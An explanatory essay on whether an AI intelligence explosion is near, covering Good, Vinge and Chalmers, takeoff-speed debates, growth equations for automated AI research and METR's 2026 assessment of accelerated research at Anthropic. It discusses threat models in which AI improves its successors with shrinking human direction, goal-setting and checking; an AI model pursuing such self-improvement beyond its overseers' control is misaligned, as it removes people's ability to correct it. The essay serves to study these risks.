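# Is an AI singularity near? The arguments for and against, and what the gap between humans and chimpanzees can tell us

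## What is an AI singularity, and what does it mean to call it near?

An AI singularity is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each generation builds a better one, and machine abilities so far exceed human ones that the future becomes hard to predict. Researchers call the runaway process an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its own more capable successors, would drive it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the singularity as the end state, the explosion as the process and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism.

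For decades the idea appeared mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. Companies that build AI now include it in their plans. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They judge that an explosion is possible and that the productivity gains from automated research are not yet large enough to trigger one, though newer systems are probably getting close.

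### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and thought it would more likely than not be built before the end of the twentieth century.

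Good had sketched another route three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a further small percentage increase in cost would reach "the baby Newton and better". People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good allowed that machine intelligence might never reach the level of gifted humans, though he doubted this.

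Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used it for the creation of minds greater than human, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His reasoning drew on an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can test possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such mental tests much faster still would open a gap with humans as wide as the one between humans and other animals. Besides AI, he thought computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain might also lead to a singularity.

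Vinge based his date range, 2005 to 2030, largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Progress in chips could then level off because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work it required, and the runaway would never start.

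Neither Good nor Vinge set the argument out so that a critic could put a finger on the step that fails. The philosopher David Chalmers did so in *The Singularity* (2010):

1. There will be AI, a system at least as intelligent as an average human (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human (soon after, absent defeaters).
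3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. Therefore there will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers argued for the arrival of AI on two grounds: the brain is a machine that people could eventually emulate, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too. The step to AI+ assumes that people will build AI by a method they can extend. For example, anyone who reaches human level with a learning algorithm can presumably improve the algorithm.

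Good's argument depends on the step to AI++, which requires what Chalmers named the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers recognised that this might be false. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might yield only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. With those figures, even an endless series of generations would end up only about 21 per cent above its starting point, far short of the gap between a mouse and a person.

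Some critics doubt that "intelligence" is a single measurable thing. Chalmers answered that the argument does not need it to be, as long as some capacity, such as programming ability, amplifies itself and is linked to abilities that people care about. This version suits the present case well, because we can ask whether a system that is better at AI research will build a successor that is better still, without first settling whether either is intelligent.

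### Possible, fast, near

Arguments about the singularity often treat three separate claims as one: that an intelligence explosion is possible, that it would be fast, and that it will start within a few years. Each claim needs different evidence. Whether an explosion is possible depends on whether self-improvement can make machines far more capable than people. Its speed depends on how much each round of improvement helps the next and how long each round takes. Its date depends on how far present systems are from being able to start it.

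Someone can consistently believe that a singularity is possible, and that it might unfold quickly once begun, without believing that it is near. Chalmers defended the possibility and thought it reasonable to suggest that the later steps might take only years. Yet he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within the next three decades, and he gave it a probability of somewhat over one half by 2100. That estimate predates modern language models, so it carries little weight now as a forecast.

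Other combinations are just as coherent. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) argues that implausible assumptions about growth are needed to claim that self-improving systems would *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. A reader who accepts this argument may still expect machines to overtake people more slowly. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that no explosion is imminent. Someone could agree with him and still believe that an explosion will eventually come and be very fast when it does. Someone could also consistently believe that the process will start soon and go slowly.

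The time AI takes to go from roughly human level to far above it is usually called takeoff speed. A takeoff of two weeks would clearly be fast, and one of thirty years slow. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the argument over speed back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson expected gradual change, like the Industrial Revolution, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later restated the gradual view as a testable prediction that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

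Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in 25 years grows by about 3 per cent a year. One that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, and would be unlike any economy people have lived in. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third. The difference matters mainly because of how much warning people would get. In a slow takeoff, governments and companies would see transformative AI coming and could test weaker systems before the dangerous ones exist. In a fast takeoff, they would have to rely on whatever they had prepared in advance.

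"Near" is also ambiguous, because people count the years to different events. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post on recent forecasts, separates AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every digital task. The term "recursive self-improvement" also has broader and narrower meanings. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it broadly enough to include cases in which humans still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. In that sense, it has clearly begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for AI that can repeatedly help to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. It reports that the industry has yet to achieve this, because people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.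 The same article quotes the declaration "We are in the Singularity", but whether that is true depends almost entirely on the speaker's definition.

"Singularity" also has a strict mathematical sense, in which a quantity grows to infinity by a definite date. Chalmers uses the word for Good's intelligence explosion instead, and Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a literal infinity. Growth would reach some limit first, perhaps far above the human level.

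### The terms of measurement

Much of the evidence consists of measurements of AI's inputs and outputs. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them and test research ideas. A company that uses half its chips to serve customers has only the other half for building the next model. Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that the same capability takes less compute. If a new training method matches last year's model with half the compute, the algorithms have become twice as efficient. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that efficiency gain, so a developer with ten times the training compute and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

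The distinction affects how fast an explosion could happen. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. An explosion driven by software alone would avoid that delay.

On the output side, a capabilities index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Suppose one model gets 90 per cent on an easy exam and another gets 40 per cent on a hard one. We can't tell which model is better from the percentages alone, but we can compare them by using the results of other models that took both exams to estimate how much harder the second is. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes such an index, the ECI, and Anthropic keeps an internal one, the AECI. The units of these scales are partly a matter of choice, and Chalmers warned that if his argument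 succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. A straight line on an index is therefore not enough to show whether the underlying abilities are growing steadily or exploding.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that the evaluation group METR measured a time horizon of about two hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, compared with a few minutes for the older GPT-4. The magazine describes this as how long a model can keep at a task before it fails, which is a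 common misreading. The figure is the time a person would need, and the model may finish in a fraction of it. The figure is also dated. Chan and colleagues write that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

### Steady progress, explosions and jumps

If an ability doubles every year, progress is very rapid but steady, because each year brings the same proportional gain. In an explosion, the doublings come closer together, so the next might take six months and the one after that three. A sudden jump is a large gain in a single step, with little warning. One new method might be enough to cause a jump, even without self-improvement.

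Steady and sudden progress can be hard to tell apart from outside. The Astral Codex Ten essay illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society is unrecognisable in the year it goes from 66 to 200, even though the rate of growth is the same. Something similar can happen when a tool has to reach a certain standard before it is worth using. A program that gets a tenth of its legal citations wrong may be useless to a law firm, while a slightly better one may transform the firm. Steady improvement would then bring sudden change to one occupation after another.

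An explosion could also begin without visible effects on the world. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their newest systems internally first, so AI could take over a substantial part of their research before anyone outside could see it. Whether AI is having dramatic effects on the world is therefore a poor guide to whether an explosion is under way. Even without an explosion, machines could surpass people in many fields if progress continued at its present steady rate, so the absence of one would be limited comfort to anyone worried about powerful AI.

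Whether a runaway is near depends on three disputed questions. The most discussed is whether AI research becomes a self-reinforcing loop. Better AI speeds up AI research, but each discovery may be harder to find than the last, and experiments may have to wait for scarce compute. Chan and colleagues think the loop could overcome such obstacles, but they call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

Present systems also fail at some things people can do. GPT-6, OpenAI's current flagship, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If a person has to step in each time this happens, the loop runs partly at human speed. People disagree about whether these failures are temporary or a sign that something essential is missing.

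The last dispute, over how large a difference it takes to produce another kind of mind, is also the oldest. It goes back to Good's example of a baby Newton, who cost only a little more than an ordinary baby. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If it wouldn't, speed can't substitute for whatever separates the two kinds of mind, and the size of that difference matters a great deal. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence that it can be small is the step from chimpanzees to humans.

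## How could AI that does AI research set off an explosion?

In 1965 Good could only imagine a machine that designs machines. The present version of his argument is about the work of researchers and engineers at AI companies. They propose changes to a model or its training, write the code to try them, run experiments and keep what works. If AI systems could do this job, the changes they found would make the next models better at research, cheaper to run, or both. The company would then replace the old models with the new ones, so a larger and more able workforce would look for the next round of changes.

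Loops like this are old. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues argue that what is new is how much of the work the product takes over. If AI does half of a research project instantly and people do the other half at their usual pace, the project takes half as long, however capable the AI becomes. If AI does 90 per cent, the project can go at most ten times as fast. This limit disappears only when AI can do every step, which is why most models of an explosion start from full automation.

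### A workforce that a company can copy

Each additional human researcher takes more than two decades to raise and train. A trained AI model is a file, so once a company has one that does good research, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, and each copy starts with everything the original learned.

The copies also don't sleep, so a program that ran all 168 hours of the week at a human pace would do about four times the work of a person with a 40-hour job. One that also worked ten times as fast would do 42 times as much. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed most of the heads of the large AI companies, predicts that within a couple of years AI systems will match people in every cognitive domain, "vastly outnumber humanity" and think much faster (quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?*, 2026).

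Chan and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. The group allows for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

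The estimate holds only if models reach expert level, they still cost about as much to run as they do today, and research gets all the computing power that OpenAI now needs for its customers. Also, 20 million researchers would not make 20 million times as much progress as one, because many would try the same thing and some work has to wait for other work to finish. Even if these problems wasted most of their work, a company would still have far more research labour than any company has ever had.

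The workforce could then grow without new chips. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. At those rates, the same money would pay for 100 times as many automated researchers after between eight months and two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Some of the fall in price came from better hardware, so reaching a 100-fold increase through software alone would take longer.

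### Is AI research the kind of work that AI does well?

Copies of an AI are of little use if the AI can't do the research. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI will soon be able to do it, because AI research resembles the part of mathematics AI already excels at. By his account, a model in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

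AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, because a model can then make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. It has done far less to pose deep questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel, who quotes Ord on this point, replies that AI companies need such originality less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want to understand, so the invention of group theory mattered more to them than the answer to any one puzzle. AI companies want a recipe for training a better model, and they can use it before anyone understands why it works. Even a system that only tested thousands of candidate recipes would be very valuable to them.

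Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind current language models. AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued to him that somebody could have invented it two years earlier. Attention, its central component, lets a model relate distant parts of a text and was already known. An AI system working nonstop with knowledge of the whole literature might have combined the pieces sooner. But we know which pieces to combine only in hindsight. A system in 2015 would have faced a vast number of other combinations, and nobody knows how many it would have had to test.

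Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that a system can improve a score only after somebody has defined it. She thinks most of the work is turning a vague aim into a measure that a model can't cheat on. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that methods that win on one measure tend to work elsewhere. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images.

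Patel concedes that present systems are worse than people at almost everything, but he expects narrow skill at AI research to produce general ability, by making as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. This requires AI researchers to be able to improve models in fields where they have no expertise. Patel cites a study by Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, which compared published training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. People who know only machine learning can do both. However, the study covers the general text on which models first train, so it is weaker evidence about fields where companies still need experts to set tasks and judge the answers.

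The comparison with mathematics is weakest on how much computing it takes to test a result. A formal proof takes little computing to check, but the only sure way to find out whether a recipe works for a very large model is to train one with it. Researchers try ideas on small models first, and Chan and colleagues point out that these trials may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, although some extrapolations from small models have succeeded.

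In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) accepts about half of Patel's case. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large clusters of chips, and he thinks this will make experiments far easier. But he doubts that easier experiments will make the models very different in nature. Good ideas would become more valuable once engineering stopped being the bottleneck. In effect, he and Patel disagree about whether the remaining advances need rare insight or only a much larger search.

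### When each round is faster than the last

Even perfect automated researchers would not guarantee an explosion. Each improvement enlarges the workforce, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Economists have a standard model of innovation that shows which effect wins. Let S be the quality of the software, such as the amount of expert work a company can get from a fixed stock of chips. Let R be research input, the effective amount of labour that goes into improving S. Then

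growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

where the growth rate is the proportional gain per year and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers improve the software at half the percentage rate once it is twice as good.

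The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. When λ is 1, r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. That doubling of research multiplies quality by four if r is 2, and by about 1.4 if r is 0.5.

As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If hiring grows at a constant rate, S settles into steady exponential growth, because the growing workforce just offsets the growing difficulty. Full automation removes the dependence on hiring. The researchers are now copies of the software, so R rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

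growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

with a different constant. Every doubling of S now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months:

| β | r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | about 40 months |
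| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 1,000 years |

When β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. According to the equation, infinitely many doublings would therefore take a total of 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. Physical limits would end the process well before then. A chip can perform only so many operations a second, and researchers must solve some problems in order. At some point r falls below 1 and the acceleration stops. The equation doesn't show where that point lies, so someone can accept that an explosion would start and still expect it to end after a modest gain.

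When β is 1, the harder problems exactly cancel the effect of the larger workforce, so progress continues at the old rate, though the company no longer has to hire anyone to sustain it. When β is 2, software improves ever more slowly, and after a century it is only about 100 times as good as at the start. Research could therefore be fully automated without causing an explosion. Whether one happens depends on r, and most historical estimates of r are above 1, with wide margins of error.

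Chan and colleagues put such estimates into the same model, with λ at 1.40, β at 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. After roughly 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today. In the model, progress becomes infinite at about 19 months, so the end of the calculation can't be a forecast. Economists have checked models of this type against growth of a few per cent a year, and an explosion would be far outside that range.

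The model also treats two kinds of improvement as one. If software becomes more efficient to run, a company can run more copies, and R rises in direct proportion to S. If it becomes more capable, the company gets better researchers, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption could be wrong in either direction. For example, perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, in which case the model underestimates the effect of gains in capability.

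### Davidson, Forethought and the September 2026 paper

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has done much to develop this argument. He and Daniel Eth made the case for a software-only explosion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered future systems that could handle the whole cycle of AI development, from choosing a research question to testing and refining the result, and concluded from the empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Their conclusion depended on systems that did not yet exist, because the AI of the time still struggled with long or loosely defined tasks.

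Ord cites a companion paper on whether the need to retrain models from scratch would block an explosion. A large training run can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the third doubling takes only about 2.6 months, so if every gain required a fresh run, training time would constrain the loop almost at once. Developers can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model, and more efficient methods shorten the runs, but it is unclear how far either can go.

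Davidson and three co-authors extended the model in 2026 to cover hardware as well as software. AI already helps to design chips, and it might one day run the robots that make them. Chan and colleagues report that, in the extended model, an explosion is possible in principle if automation advances fast enough in both fields, even though some tasks remain hard to automate. This answers the objection that a single task only humans can do must hold back everything else, but only if the hard-to-automate tasks keep disappearing. There are no data yet on which tasks would remain.

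Some of Forethought's argument does not depend on the loop. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) expect very rapid technological development even if AI never improves itself, developers stop adding compute, and algorithms improve more slowly, because the amount of thinking that machines do is growing so fast. According to *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, an essay that draws on their work, AI's cognitive labour has grown hundreds of times faster than that of people. If so, AI progress could slow 100-fold and machine labour would still grow several times faster than human labour. This would speed up technology in general, but much of that depends on factories, field trials and laboratories as well as thought.

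The most prominent recent statement of the loop argument is Chan and colleagues' paper of September 2026. Besides Hinton and Bengio, its 22 authors include Davidson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026), in *Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion*, notes that they wrote in a personal capacity. The scientists from AI companies know more than outsiders about what the newest systems can do, but they also work for firms that profit when people believe those systems are powerful. To its credit, the paper discusses at some length what could prevent an explosion.

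Its authors name four obstacles:

- **Diminishing returns.** In fields from agriculture to drug development, it has taken more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress.
- **Compute and data.** Experiments need chips, and the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress.
- **Tasks that resist automation.** People would have to keep doing these at their own pace.
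- **Slow processes.** Long training runs are the main example.

The authors judge that the loop could overcome all four obstacles, but their evidence is uneven. They have estimates of r for diminishing returns, but they call the evidence on compute mixed and say direct evidence on slow processes is lacking. The data obstacle varies by field. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, but in biology they may have to wait for experiments. An explosion confined to software could therefore produce systems far ahead of people in some subjects but short of evidence in others.

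### Working backwards from a doubled pace

The growth model assumes full automation and predicts what would follow. In November 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, instead worked backward from observed progress. A METR investigation had just found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce that result.

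Cotra starts with effective compute, which grows through better algorithms and more training compute. AI that helps researchers speeds up algorithmic progress but adds no training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If the two had contributed equally to growth, each would have supplied one unit of the old pace of two. Doubling that pace to four would take three units from algorithms, so they would have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

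Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so speeding up their work alone brings a less than proportional gain. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally. In the simplest economic model, this means that progress rises with the square root of labour when compute grows as before. For algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, labour must then rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. This estimate depends heavily on the equal weighting. Labour would need to rise only about 3 to 5 times if it counted for two-thirds, but 8 to 27 times if it counted for one-third.

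Finally, Cotra accounts for faster progress using up the easy ideas sooner, so that after several months at the new pace each further gain takes more work. She therefore raises her estimate of the present uplift, the number of times faster people work with AI than without it, to perhaps 10, though she calls this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar uplift of about 12 from internal models, but people are poor judges of how much their tools speed them up.

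Cotra compares ten times the labour to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. This differs from having ten times the staff, who would have to coordinate and would often duplicate one another's work. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration however many people it hired.

Cotra writes that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her assumptions also show why the gains might not compound. A square-root return to labour means that λ is one half, so with experimental compute held fixed, a fully automated loop would accelerate only if β were also below one half. Because people join the company no faster than before, the uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the doubled pace. If it stayed at 10, Anthropic would keep the extra progress it had made, but its rate of progress would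 gradually fall back towards the old one.

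## How much is AI already speeding up its own development?

Cotra's calculation started from a measurement at one company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of the nonprofit METR studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

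METR had reasons to expect a smaller effect, because given diminishing returns and the need for ever more compute, some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to cause a clear speed-up across the whole company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

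### What METR examined and found

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for models it had not released, along with data on training compute, the efficiency of its training methods, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also read internal surveys and documents and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases because it considered it too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR's analysis therefore relies on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

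The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

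After weighing the benchmarks, internal data and interviews, most of the METR staff on the project estimated "around twice" the old rate for tasks that someone can specify precisely. They disagreed among themselves and wrote that they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is much less sure what did. Its staff guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. Taken literally, this means if Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, it would still move at about 1.2 times that pace without AI's help. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain the 80 per cent is, and Anthropic's staff do not agree on a figure. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One person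 at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

One researcher told METR that trying a single idea used to take a day or two of work, so some experiments never happened, but that with AI people now try many more. The researchers still choose what to try, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly through this kind of assistance. METR did see some signs that AI working on its own would soon contribute more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view as that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

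METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. But its staff say they are not confident in this finding, and they changed their minds about individual bottlenecks several times as more detailed information arrived. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outsiders can't tell how close any potential bottleneck was to being significant.

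### How firm is the doubling?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the benchmark result look more certain than it is. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale.

The result depends heavily on those assumptions. To compare easy tests with hard ones, an index has to assume how the difficulty of tasks is spread. The further the hardest tasks are assumed to lie beyond the rest, the more points a model earns for solving them. When METR varied this assumption, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 times, which is almost none, to 2.9 times, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

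Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate is also sensitive to which companies are included, falling to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. One possible reason is that Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, and METR itself says it may have overestimated the change for this reason. A company that starts behind and catches up will show a sharp acceleration even if the industry's best models have improved at a fairly even rate.

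The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has improved fastest on these tasks, for the reasons Patel gave about mathematics. METR also has doubts about how far the acceleration extends to broader and less clearly defined work. If it doesn't, Anthropic's models could be getting better at research engineering twice as fast while improving much more slowly at deciding which research is worth doing.

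METR thinks it might also have underestimated the pace. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, automating more research tasks may speed up progress, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects on the world.

The shape of the trend matters as much as its average slope. If one unusually good model gains six months' worth of points at once and progress then returns to its old rate, a line through that year's scores will be steeper than before, even though nothing has permanently sped up. A lasting change to twice the old rate would be more important, but progress would still be steady, whereas an explosion requires the slope to keep rising. The newest unreleased models made METR more inclined to favor a lasting change over a single jump. But one year of scores from a few models is very little data for telling a lasting change from a slope that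 is still rising.

### Most of the evidence is secret

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative. METR could still state its general conclusions freely and indicate where they depended on what was removed. It concedes that readers must therefore rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

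The public evidence by itself justifies less confidence than METR has. The benchmark analysis alone is compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's staff settled on a factor of about two partly because of evidence they can't share. They also write that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not have convinced every reader.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by arguing that explaining what is driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. The argument is reasonable, but it would also justify secrecy when outsiders most need to know what is happening.

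Anthropic and METR both have interests in the result. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later in November. Investors might welcome news of rapid progress, but the finding was also awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

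Anthropic's public account had been more modest. In its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the speed-up at the time.

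The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but companies tie safety commitments to such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

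More evidence may soon become public. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. In October, the company gave six METR employees office space and roughly the access that its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that this team can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design. These redaction terms are much narrower than those for the November assessment. But both arrangements cover only Anthropic, and nobody has published a comparable outside study of OpenAI or Google.

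### Why the public trend looks steadier

Measurements from outside the companies show less of a speedup. On Epoch's public index, the ECI, the best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates a rise of 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, so the ECI gives little sign that the pace of progress doubled in the last year.

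Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to data from 2023 onward and found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of its four measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Other curves fitted nearly as well on any single measure, so Epoch could not settle on a precise rate. The acceleration seems to have come from a new way of training and using models, so a faster trend alone doesn't show that AI has begun to improve itself.

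Unreleased models could explain part of the difference between the ECI and METR's result. A public index can include a model only after outsiders can test it, but METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Anthropic finished training the models METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

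A growing delay before release can hide an acceleration entirely. Suppose a company's internal models gain 20 points over a year, while the delay between internal use and release grows from two months to eight. The models it releases that year would represent only six months of internal progress, so outsiders would see a gain of about 10 points and underestimate the company's speed by half.

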